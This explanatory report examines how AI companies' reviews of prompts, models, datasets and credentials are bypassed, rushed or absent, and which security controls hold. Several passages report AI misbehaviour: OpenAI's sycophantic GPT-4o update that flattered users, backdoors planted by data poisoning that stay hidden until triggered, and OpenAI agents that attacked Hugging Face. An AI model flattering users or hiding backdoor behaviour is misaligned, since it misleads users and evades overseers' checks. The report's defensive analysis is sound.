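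People noticed both edits because the results were so odd. Platformer expects later interventions to be subtler and better matched to what the user asked. A prompt that biased answers slightly might stay in use for months without a complaint, so the known cases probably don't show how often such edits happen.

A whole company can bypass a review too. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board for new models. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021 and reviewed models "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an investigation published by *The New Yorker* in April 2026 alleges that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice.

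The main claim holds up fairly well. Microsoft first denied it and later confirmed it, according to Madhyamam. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian deployment among the red flags that led OpenAI's board to briefly dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Some other evidence is weaker than it looks. Fortune (2023) found a complaint on Microsoft's support forum from 23 November 2022, in which a user said the company's chatbot had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". The complaint is evidence that users had access to a badly behaved chatbot at the right time, but it doesn't identify the model. In 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020 with "earlier models". The claim that OpenAI advised against the test is based on the magazine's interviews and documents.

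Microsoft also told the British government that it had used the joint review for GPT-4. This is consistent with the Indian test if the review came later and covered the public launch. Staff who think a trial comes before release may honestly believe that the release review does not apply yet, even though people in the trial are already getting the model's answers.

### Changes that no review covered

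Release reviews usually exist to protect customers, so they apply to products customers will use and not to internal tools. A company can easily have a strict review process for its products and none for the changes a researcher makes to her own sandbox.

The untested changes to OpenAI's sandboxes fit this pattern. The three people who made that claim to Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, also said the company had not done regular security reviews of its internal tools. Nothing in the report suggests that an attacker used one of the altered sandboxes, or that the sandboxes played a part in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The sources describe a weakness, and the harm from it is unknown.

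OpenAI replied that it now does such reviews, but did not say when they began or whether one can stop a researcher from using a modified tool. One of Reuters' sources said that in August the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. After Reuters asked for comment, the company announced its "next internal security sprint". Moving that many engineers is a serious commitment, but the standing review matters more because researchers will keep altering their tools every week after the sprint ends.

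A missing review is harder for outsiders to spot than a bypassed one. If no review was required, nobody has broken a rule, so there is no violation to report or employee to discipline. The absence usually becomes public when something goes wrong or when former staff talk to a reporter.

### Too little time to find anything

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o, which it had released that May. The article, reprinted in the Sun Journal, cites three anonymous people. They said some members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol, meant to prevent catastrophic harm, to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that the testing took one week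 and quotes one source as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

The schedule is stronger evidence than the party, though people remember the party best. Companies book parties early and can cancel them. When a launch date leaves no room for a bad result, a finding in the last days of testing helps only if somebody is willing to postpone the launch.

A short test loses some kinds of fault much faster than others. Suppose testers hold 300 trial conversations a day and a dangerous answer turns up about once in 2,000. In a five-day week they hold 1,500 conversations, and their chance of seeing the fault at least once is:

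1 − 0.9995¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.53, or about 53%.

In eight weeks testers hold 12,000 conversations, and the chance of seeing the fault rises above 99%. These rates are invented. If the fault turned up once in 100 conversations, testers would almost certainly see it within the week, so the short schedule would make little difference. But tests for catastrophic misuse mostly look for rare behaviour, which testers are more likely to miss on a short schedule. Testers also need time to understand a fault, and engineers need time to fix it and test again.

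A lawsuit has since made a stronger accusation about the same events. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a single week. If true, GPT-4o's review was overruled as well as compressed. These are allegations in a complaint, not court findings. The complaint also quotes the employee's remark about the party, but the *Post* had already printed it, so it should not count as a second witness.

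Companies can move launch dates when they want to. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was delaying its Astra model out of concern that hackers could use it to outpace human defenders. The company was already under heavy criticism over the Hugging Face break-in, which must have made the delay easier to justify.

### When the people in charge overrule the doubt

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, including when they were angry or about to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. The account is unusually useful because OpenAI had little to gain from publishing it.

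The update went through a long review. OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, and safety tests that could block a launch. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. The automated results looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new model.

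Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not report sycophancy, and several were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time. With good test results but uneasy testers, OpenAI launched the model, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call."

OpenAI trained the update partly on a new signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests also look at the same kind of ratings, so part of the review scored the model on what it had been trained to optimise. OpenAI says only that the A/B tests lacked the right signals, but a flattering model seems unlikely to have done badly on those ratings.

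Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule its human testers. Interconnects, a newsletter on how companies train models, is more sympathetic, noting that odd-feeling models are common during development and can be very hard to diagnose, and that OpenAI had something like hundreds of other signals to weigh. This is a fair defence of the people who decided. If testers find half of all candidate models a bit off, stopping every one of them would block many releases. OpenAI does not report how often its testers have such doubts about models that turn out fine, and knowing this would settle much of the disagreement.

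OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, then began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The prompt edit went live much faster than the full rollback, which makes it a fair example of what an emergency route is for.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, deception or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is someone's judgement. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The first promise matters most because it gives testers some power to stop a release based on their doubts. Whether it works depends on whether OpenAI acts on those doubts when a model's metrics look good and its launch date is close.

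### Sabotage of a training run

Release reviews check work before it reaches users, so they give little protection against an insider who wrecks it long before anyone proposes a release.

Fortune (2024) reported in October 2024 that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, had confirmed firing an intern who "maliciously interfered" with its AI training. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleges that the intern, a doctoral student surnamed Tian, tampered with a research project's code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the project allocated resources. The company dismissed him in August and says that the project belonged to a team working on commercial technology and that the tampering did not affect its official projects or its business. According to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*, ByteDance also rejected rumours that the damage ran to millions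 of dollars and involved thousands of graphics processors.

ByteDance then sued Tian in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. Insurance Journal's *China's ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) notes that Chinese companies often sue employees but rarely sue interns or seek this much. The reports were written when the suit was filed, before any judgment, so ByteDance's account remains an allegation. The account is also slightly awkward because the company publicly plays down the harm while seeking a large sum.

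If the allegation is true, one intern had weeks to change code that a training project depended on before anybody stopped him. Requiring a second person to approve changes to the repository and the training run, and limiting each intern's account to the work he needed, would have helped. ByteDance has not said which of these controls it had.

Set against the six steps of the refund change, the cases fail in different places.

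| Case | Kind of failure | What it lacked | Who vouches for the account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok, February 2025 | Bypassed or absent | Step 3: a second person reading the line | An xAI co-founder |
| Grok, May 2025 | Bypassed | Step 4: a system that refuses an unapproved change | xAI, which named nobody |
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Bypassed | Step 4: approval from the joint board | *The New Yorker*, with later confirmation from Microsoft |
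| OpenAI's internal test tools | Absent | Step 2: a security test after each change | Three unnamed people |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Compressed | Step 2: enough time to test | Three unnamed people |
| Sycophancy update, April 2025 | Overruled, and partly absent | Step 2: a test for sycophancy; step 4: testers with the power to block | OpenAI |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Alleged sabotage | Approval of changes before the training run | ByteDance, as claimant |

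### Why code review misses prompts, settings and datasets

Code review relies on a few properties of code and how it is released. A change appears as a short list of altered lines, a colleague who reads them can usually work out what they will do, and automated tests either pass or fail. In most companies, code also reaches users only through a program that fetches it from the repository, so a change has to go through review before release.

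A changed line in a prompt is easy to read, but its effect is often hard to predict because the model responds to the whole prompt at once. Platformer mentions a 17,000-word version of the prompt for Anthropic's Claude, in which the writer Drew Breunig found many "hotfixes", short instructions that the company had apparently inserted to correct problems after release. A reviewer can't check a new line by eye against the rest of a prompt that long. OpenAI's sycophancy update shows the same difficulty. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, who said that the update first launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour.

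Prompts are also quick to change. Two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that someone who wanted to alter a bot's output very fast, with no regard for the rest of the system, would edit the system prompt. Platformer contrasts this with an experiment in which Anthropic made a version of Claude obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge by finding the parts of the network that represented the bridge and strengthening them. That work takes specialists and time, so colleagues have many chances to ask what it is for, whereas one person can edit a prompt in a text box.

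A setting can be a single number, such as the score at which a filter blocks an answer or the weight that training gives to one kind of feedback. A reviewer who sees 0.2 become 0.3 has little to object to. OpenAI's update combined several candidate changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A process that approves settings one at a time will miss such combined effects, so someone also has to test the combination before launch.

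Changes to datasets can skip review because the datasets are too big to keep in a code repository, so the code usually holds only the data's location. If a data scientist adds rows to the file at that location, the code does not change, and code reviewers have nothing to approve. The next nightly retraining job then uses the new rows.

Reading the data is a poor substitute. Suppose somebody adds 500 bad rows to a set of 400,000 and a careful reviewer reads 200 rows at random. She has about a 22% chance of seeing even one bad row, and she would still have to recognise it as bad.

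Testing the finished model can also fail. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a research programme on backdoors that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, began in 2019. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning training data, and the model then behaves normally in ordinary tests until a particular trigger appears. In one example, poisoned data teaches an intrusion detector to ignore any traffic carrying the attacker's hidden mark. Teams in the programme found ways to detect such backdoors, but a method that worked for one kind of AI often failed on another. The researchers call the problem unsolved for large language models, and say that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be sure the model is clean.

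They studied deliberate attacks, which are surely much rarer than mislabelled or badly chosen data. But they also found that models pick up exploitable faults from flawed data without any attacker, so careless additions can do some of the same harm. Since neither reading nor testing reliably catches a bad row, it is more useful for a reviewer to ask where the new data came from, who added it and whether a second person agreed before the training run began.

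## Why do capable staff work around security rules?

Research on workplaces suggests that many employees know a rule, agree with its aim and break it anyway because following it would stop them getting their work done. Security departments tend to assume that staff who break a rule don't understand it, so they respond with more training, which doesn't remove obstacles such as a two-day wait for access.

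### The compliance budget

Suppose the data scientist working on the customer-support assistant needs access to a second data store. An official request takes two days, and borrowing a colleague's key takes a minute. Her manager will judge her on whether the assistant improves, and nobody will praise her for waiting. She gets all the benefit of borrowing the key, but the company bears most of the risk.

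Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, treat following security rules as an economic decision. They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies, and found that the burdens and benefits to the employee, both actual and expected, were key factors. The "budget" is the effort a person is willing to put into complying. They also found that people comply up to a certain point, after which compliance drops off.

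If all security rules draw on the same limited patience, a useless rule can make staff less likely to follow a useful one. Someone who has spent the morning dealing with forced password changes and pop-up warnings is less likely to create a separate key for a ten-minute test. A company should therefore drop rules that add little protection, so that staff have more patience for the important ones.

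The theory's weakness is that it can explain almost any behaviour afterwards, by saying that an employee who complied had budget left and one who didn't had run out. It predicts behaviour only if somebody separately measures the time or effort a rule takes, for example by timing access requests. Seventeen interviews also can't show where the threshold lies or how much it varies between people.

### Shadow security

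*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) provides the most detailed evidence, from 118 interviews of about 50 minutes each at one multinational company. The staff interviewed worked in the US and UK, in jobs from customer service and finance to network maintenance. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it.

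Many of the same people described breaking the rules. Forty-seven said following them slowed their work, and 38 said slow IT support sometimes forced them to find their own solutions. Thirteen described colleagues using one another's accounts because official access took too long. One new team member used other people's logins for about four months, until he got his own access when he was about to leave.

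"Shadow security" means the precautions staff devise for themselves when they think they can't follow the official rule. Thirty-seven people wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used, then took some care to protect the paper. Another employee copied files to an unencrypted memory stick because it was quicker and deleted them afterwards, knowing that this was imperfect. Such precautions can give a false sense of security, since deleted files are often recoverable and the stick could be lost before he deleted anything.

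Kirlappos and colleagues sort the causes of rule-breaking into three groups:

- The employee doesn't know the rule or the risk.
- Following the rule costs too much time or effort.
- Following the rule is impossible, because the approved tool doesn't work or the employee can't get access to it.

Only the first is a lack of knowledge. In the other two, staff may see training as the security department wasting more of their time, and their irritation can spread to rules that are easy to follow.

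Participants answered an invitation in a company newsletter, so people who cared about security may have been more likely to volunteer. The researchers asked about policies without pressing anyone to confess, so the 13 mentions of borrowed accounts probably understate how common the practice was.

A larger study, *Comply or die is dead* (2013), reached a similar conclusion. It analysed 126 interviews and a follow-up survey of 1,256 employees, and found that people broke policy mainly because security conflicted with productive work. Its interviews probably overlap with those in the shadow-security study, so the survey is more independent evidence. The same research group later found further workarounds at a different organisation. Much of this work comes from Angela Sasse and her colleagues at University College London, and replication by other groups would make it more convincing.

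### Shortcuts that have not gone wrong yet

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people come to accept a danger that hasn't yet hurt them. She used official records and interviews to examine why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets, but the shuttles came home safely, and engineers and managers gradually treated the damage as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

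She also argued that most of those involved believed they were following the rules. Her explanation therefore fits a data scientist who knows that the company bans shared keys less well than a team that has shared one key for so long that new members assume this is allowed.

A team that notices no leaks for a few years can easily conclude, wrongly, that sharing a key is safe. In the earlier example of 12 people sharing one key, the invented chance of a leak was about 21% a year. At that rate, about 49% of such teams would go three years without a leak (0.786³ ≈ 0.49), and some of the others wouldn't know that their key had leaked.

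The shadow-security interviews modestly support this idea. Twenty-one participants said that hearing about past security incidents had made them more aware of the risks. Another said the first trick anyone taught him on the job was to have senders change a file's type so it would get past the company's filter.

Vaughan's evidence comes from a single disaster, which she studied knowing how it ended. To test whether her idea applies to credential sharing, researchers would need to follow teams for several years and see whether shortcuts spread most where nothing had gone wrong, which one-time interviews can't show.

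### Whose job is security in machine learning?

The studies of machine-learning practitioners instead found that many participants didn't know about the attacks. Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure these systems, according to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026). Boenisch and colleagues (2021) found that practitioners had low awareness of security and privacy threats and put working features first. *Comparative Insights* gives that study's sample size as 72, while *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) gives 83.

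Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021). The participants knew machine learning well but were familiar with few of the attacks on it. Some treated protecting models as someone else's responsibility.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, looked more closely at why companies leave their models undefended. They interviewed 21 data scientists, engineers and analysts on five continents, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. They left security out of the recruitment notice to avoid attracting people already interested in it. Nearly half the participants had not heard of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that fool a model, corrupt its training data or extract information from it. Only one had ever put a defence in place.

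When the researchers asked who was responsible for security, one participant said that no particular person was, and another said that nobody at the companies where he worked cared about protecting the algorithms. Others named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department or the company's owner. A few acted without being told to, including one who removed private information from a dataset because he thought somebody should.

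Some of them also described pressures that knowledge alone wouldn't remove. One said his projects were "squeezed into very short time intervals", leaving no time or energy for defences. Another, who worked on models for a bank, said accuracy mattered too much to give any up, so security staff would have to adapt. A third said the information security team lived in a different world from his. The researchers don't treat their sample as representative, and a freelancer may feel less responsible for a client's security than a permanent employee does.

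These studies are weaker evidence about shared credentials than they first appear, because staff who don't know how to poison a dataset may still know the rule about passwords. Several of Mink's participants had taken general company courses on passwords, access to code and data, and fake emails, but no participant reported learning about attacks on models in such a course. The courses apparently covered familiar risks but not those specific to the participants' work.

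Practitioners' lack of concern about attacks on machine learning may also be partly reasonable. *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey by Grosse and colleagues, concluded that such attacks were less common in practice than ordinary security incidents. A data scientist with one free afternoon in 2022 would probably have done more good by removing old access keys than by defending her model against manipulated images.

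Recent studies suggest that confusion about responsibility continues. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), some industry participants felt that security measures were not well thought out and lagged behind the technology. One said that companies do very little to check whether the data they acquire has been made malicious. Participants also said that a company can't assure its clients that its AI is secure because it can't be sure of its own vendors.

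Coding assistants can also make it unclear who is responsible for security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) examined how these tools affect developers' attention to security. Some developers reported being unsure who answers for AI-generated code, relying on team processes, or treating security as less important than features or deadlines. The paper also describes developers who accept personal responsibility, and some who say feedback from AI made them more attentive. It does not show how common each attitude is.

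### Warnings and openness at OpenAI

The best-documented dispute at an AI company is hard to explain by ignorance, because employees had warned about the risk. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, published on 29 September 2026, describes emails that two of them sent months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The workers said the company added no security measures in response.

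OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. The newspaper disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. But its reporters had seen messages from the employees, so the account doesn't rely only on anonymous sources' memories.

Five people told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that staff had raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board, some before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came away believing that managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Company spokesperson Elana Widmann replied that OpenAI invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is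 working.

One of the earlier warnings was a 2023 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which he shared with some board members after an outsider stole details of GPT-4 that year. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 and said the memo was not the reason, while The Information reported that the company had accused him of leaking, according to Fortune (2024).

The executives faced the same kind of choice as the data scientist with the borrowed key, but the pressure came from a launch date rather than a two-day wait. They would have learned little from training, since their own employees had already explained the problem. Staff who see managers trade security for speed may conclude that they can do the same. In the shadow-security study, eight participants said the company seemed to ignore the problems they reported, and Kirlappos and colleagues argue that this encourages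 employees to make their own arrangements.

OpenAI staff who used their broad access to the shared repository weren't breaking a rule, so the openness of the company's code needs a separate explanation. Machine-learning research grew out of universities, where scientists discuss their work freely. Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that openness, both to attract staff and to encourage new ideas. Engineers who can read one another's code can also reuse it and spot mistakes, and closing everything off would make both harder.

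AI has made that openness riskier, because AI agents can now search a repository whose size and complexity may once have put off attackers. OpenAI and one of Reuters' sources say the company has restricted access to sensitive work. Anthropic has faced a similar problem. In late October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the data accessed included some business contacts and basic account records. Reuters printed no comment from Anthropic on the Slack channels.

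OpenAI has since hired Cathedral to test its defences and raised its rewards for outsiders who report flaws, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). The new maximum is $172,000, whereas the company paid Hacktron $6,500 for showing that it could break into staff accounts in July, after its security chief had called the researchers' efforts "pretty sad" and then apologised. Higher rewards give outsiders a reason to report problems but do little for employees whose warnings go unanswered. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter about being dismissed, Korbak, Wang and Balesni complain that staff no longer know where the limits are.

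### When should training help?

Each explanation predicts a different effect from training. The last column below contains predictions, not results.

| Why the rule fails | Example in an AI team | What training should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff don't know the risk | A data scientist deletes a key from her notebook but leaves it in the saved output | Help a good deal |
| Following the rule takes too long | She borrows a key to avoid a two-day wait | Help a little, if it makes the risk seem more serious |
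| Following the rule is impossible | A new colleague has no working login for four months | Nothing |
| The shortcut has never caused harm | A team has used one key for three years without a known leak | Help for a while, if it shows staff real damage |
| Staff think security is someone else's job | Everyone assumes another team has checked the new training data | Help only if the company has given somebody that job |

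Training could still help under the compliance budget. If people weigh the drawbacks of following a rule against the benefits, a course that convinces them a leak would hurt their own project might change some decisions. But that benefit would have to outweigh the time the rule takes every week, and the course itself takes time.

In most of the workarounds that Kirlappos and colleagues describe, employees seemed to recognise that their method was insecure, but justified it because it saved time or because the official way was impossible. More password training would have taught them little. This is the strongest evidence that the burden of following security rules matters more than ignorance of them.

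The same interviews contain evidence for training. Sixty-two participants said the company communicated too little about security, and 56 named communication as the main reason they behaved securely. The three managers in the study had received no security training, although staff relied on managers for advice. Kirlappos and colleagues recommend training managers and removing rules that don't fit the work. The same person can break rules both because they don't know them and because following them takes too much effort.

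There is fairly good evidence that staff break rules they understand when following them takes too much time or effort, but poor evidence on how often this happens compared with rule-breaking out of ignorance. The evidence comes mostly from people describing their own behaviour, and blaming a slow IT department is more comfortable than admitting carelessness. The main studies also took place in ordinary companies more than a decade ago. AI teams may be more likely to work around rules because they face intense competition, or less likely because they can often create a new key in seconds. Randomised trials of phishing training test the value of teaching more directly, but they don't test what happens when a company makes the secure route faster.

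A company could get a rough answer from its own records by comparing how long each team waits for access with how often its members use somebody else's login. If borrowing is concentrated in the teams that wait longest, the wait is the more likely cause, and faster approvals should reduce it. If teams that get access within minutes borrow logins just as often, ignorance or habit is more likely, and training is more likely to help. The comparison would miss borrowing that looks normal in the logs, and teams with long waits may differ in other ways. A better test would be to speed up access for a randomly chosen half of those teams.

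## Which technical controls hold when staff cut corners?

A technical control holds when the system blocks a shortcut or makes it nearly useless, even if staff forget or ignore the rule. Most controls have exceptions, which busy people find. Staff also work around rules that take too long to follow, so a control's speed matters almost as much as its strength.

### Accounts that belong to one person

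With single sign-on, an employee logs in once to the company's identity service, which then signs her in to the code repository, the experiment tracker and the cluster. The logs record her actions under her own name, and when she leaves, the company closes one account instead of searching twenty tools for hers.

Single sign-on covers only the tools the company has connected to it. If a small AI service doesn't support single sign-on, or charges extra for it, a team will often buy one subscription and share the password. On some services, an API key keeps working after the login that created it is closed, so when someone leaves, the company has to cancel their keys as well as their account.

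A hardware key protects logins with a secret that never leaves a small device or a chip inside a phone or laptop. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, and the device signs it together with the address of the site the browser is visiting. A fake login page can pass on a password and a phone approval, but the real site rejects the signature because it covers the wrong address. Lending a login also becomes awkward, since only one person can have the device at a time.

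Companies keep a backup login method for staff who lose their devices, such as a text message or a call to the help desk. Attackers tend to target this backup, which may be much weaker than the main method. Malware on a laptop can also copy the session token after a legitimate login.

Programs cannot tap a device to log in, so they mostly still use stored keys. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes hardware-bound logins for coding agents, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that link AI assistants to outside tools. Of these servers, 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password. The paper adds that a service often can't distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person whose key the agent uses. A company that gives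 every employee an individual account can therefore still lose track of who did what once agents use those employees' keys.

### A one-hour token and a one-year key

The nightly job that retrains the customer-support assistant traditionally logs in with a stored key. A short-lived token removes the need to store anything:

1. The job starts, and the platform running it issues a signed statement of which job it is and which repository it came from.
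2. The job presents that statement to the cloud service that holds the data.
3. The cloud service checks the signature and compares the statement with a rule the team wrote beforehand.
4. If they match, it issues a token that can read the chats and write new weights for one hour.
5. The token expires, and nobody has to remember to cancel it.

The table compares what a thief gets from a copy of this token with what he gets from a key that lasts a year.

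| What happens | One-hour token | One-year key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An engineer publishes it on GitHub 10 minutes after it was issued | 50 minutes of access | Almost 12 months |
| Somebody finds it in a notebook's saved output a week later | Nothing | About 51 weeks |
| A former colleague tries it a month after it was issued | Nothing | About 11 months |
| A thief controls the machine that runs the job | A new token every hour until the company shuts him out | The key, which he can take away and use elsewhere |

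If a copy leaks at a random moment in its life, a one-hour token has on average half an hour left and a one-year key has six months, a ratio of 8,760 to one. The reduction in risk is smaller than that because some attackers use leaked credentials within minutes. Clutch Security, which secures machine accounts, deliberately leaked access keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, on many sites. According to Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024), attackers tended to use the keys on GitHub and Docker Hub, a library of container images, within minutes. Keys on PyPI, a library of Python packages, went unused for several hours. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks for a security training institute, also saw attempts to use keys within minutes of their being posted to GitHub, though almost all the attempts came from one company.

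With 45 minutes left on a stolen token, a thief could still copy about 340 gigabytes at one gigabit per second, probably more than enough for every customer chat the company holds. Expiry mainly helps when a thief finds a token late, such as in an old notebook or a forgotten chat message, which is how a lot of AI teams leak them.

Staff weaken short-lived tokens in fairly predictable ways. They write a rule that accepts any job from any of the company's repositories, so anyone who can edit the least important job can obtain a powerful token. An engineer whose three-week training run died because its token failed to renew will ask for the longest lifetime the system allows. Someone debugging on a laptop will create a permanent key for temporary use unless the cloud service blocks permanent keys.

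### Narrow permissions

A thief can use a stolen key only until it expires and only for what its permissions allow. A key that can only read one folder of chats cannot be used to delete them or access the model weights.

Granting broad permissions is usually the fastest way to clear an error message, so staff do it under pressure and seldom narrow them later. *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026), from Truffle Security, a company that sells secret-scanning software, found that 976 of the 1,157 users whose permissions could be listed were full administrators. That 84% is too high for leaked keys in general, because administrators' keys are more likely to let a researcher list permissions at all. A more reliable figure is that about one in six of the 64,024 leaked keys was a root key, which controls the whole account and whose permissions nobody can narrow.

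Companies can block root keys and limit the permissions any new key can have. They can also check which permissions each key uses and remove the others. This can break a job that runs only once a year, so the team needs a quick way to restore a permission. Without one, the team will soon go back to requesting every permission.

### Scanning before a commit is accepted

GitHub's version of this control, push protection, runs when a developer sends changes from her laptop to the repository. GitHub checks the changes for text in the format of a known kind of key. If it finds any, it refuses the upload, which keeps the key out of the repository's history, and shows her the type of key, where it is and how to remove it.

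GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023) explains that push protection deliberately blocks only kinds of secret that rarely produce false alarms. A key from a large provider often begins with recognisable characters, but a database password can be almost any text and may get through.

According to GitHub, a developer can also override the block by marking the secret as a false positive, a test or something to fix later. GitHub's *Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations* (2023) describes a page where companies can see separate counts of blocked and bypassed secrets, along with the usual reasons for bypassing. If the security team never reads the "fix later" list, the block is in effect optional. Newer settings also allow standing exemptions. *GitHub adds 37 new secret detectors in March* (2026) mentions the service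 accounts that build and release software as candidates, and those accounts often hold the most powerful credentials.

GitHub reported in April 2025 that its check for secrets in pushed code was blocking several a minute, and had blocked millions since becoming the default for public repositories the year before. GitHub also counted more than 39 million leaked secrets in 2024. These are the vendor's own figures, with no comparison group, and some of the blocked secrets may already have stopped working. They show that the check catches many secrets, but not how much it reduces leaks.

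GitHub also cites a 2023 comparison in which 75% of its scanner's alerts were real secrets, against 46% for the next best tool. This measure, called precision, doesn't count the secrets a tool misses, so a tool that flags only the obvious ones can score well.

GitHub's own clean-up shows how much work remains after detection. GitHub reported in July 2026 that its security team had turned on secret scanning across more than 15,000 internal repositories and received over 20,000 alerts. About 18,000 came from five repositories and involved only inactive secrets, many of them fakes for testing the scanner. The remaining 2,000 or so took up most of the nine-month clean-up, partly because nobody knew who owned some of the repositories, and it is hard to replace a key without finding its owner. GitHub did not let teams opt out, and it made secret clean-up part of how it measures their engineering.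 A company without GitHub's staff or its ability to change the scanner as needed would probably take longer.

### Automatic revocation, and how long leaked keys last

If a key leaks anyway, the safest response is to cancel it. GitHub passes keys exposed in public repositories to the companies that issued them, and some issuers cancel them at once. GitHub cites Mergify, a tool for managing code changes, which cancels the key and notifies its owner. Hundreds of issuers, including OpenAI, take part in the scheme.

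Without automation, most leaked keys keep working. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* (2026) followed more than 22,000 working secrets from the code-hosting services GitLab and Bitbucket. The company reported them to users and issuers in autumn 2025, and six months later 80.9% still worked. For 63.7% of developers, the company found no attempt at a fix. Of the repositories with live secrets, 33% had a newer version of the file without the key. Some developers deleted the repository, and a few rewrote its history, but none of these steps cancels a key.

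| Study | What it followed | Result | Reason for caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truffle Security, GitLab and Bitbucket | 22,000 secrets that worked in autumn 2025 | 80.9% worked six months later | Vendor; nobody knows how many owners read the warning |
| Truffle Security, AWS | 10,616 keys that scanners found between August 2022 and August 2026 | 88% worked on 10 August 2026 | Vendor; some of the leaks were recent |
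| GitGuardian | Working secrets in public code, by year of detection | 64% from 2022 and 77% from 2025 still work | Vendor; covers only secrets it can test |
| *Keys on Doormats* | Working credentials on public websites | Exposed for 12 months on average | Measures how long a key stays visible, which differs from how long it works |

*Keys on Doormats* (2026), an academic study of nine snapshots of a web archive, found 10% fewer active credentials after a month. This gives some independent support to scanner vendors' claim that credential owners are slow to deactivate them.

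Developers who don't cancel a leaked key in the first few days seem unlikely to do so later. Truffle Security's *Most publicly leaked keys are never revoked* found that developers who cancelled a key usually did so within three days. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) fits this pattern. The share of secrets still working was only 13 percentage points lower for those from 2022 than for those from 2025, even though owners had three more years to cancel the older ones. GitGuardian attributes this to fear of breaking live services. That is plausible for companies, but it can't explain most of the AWS keys, whose accounts typically spent three cents in July 2026 and look like abandoned experiments.

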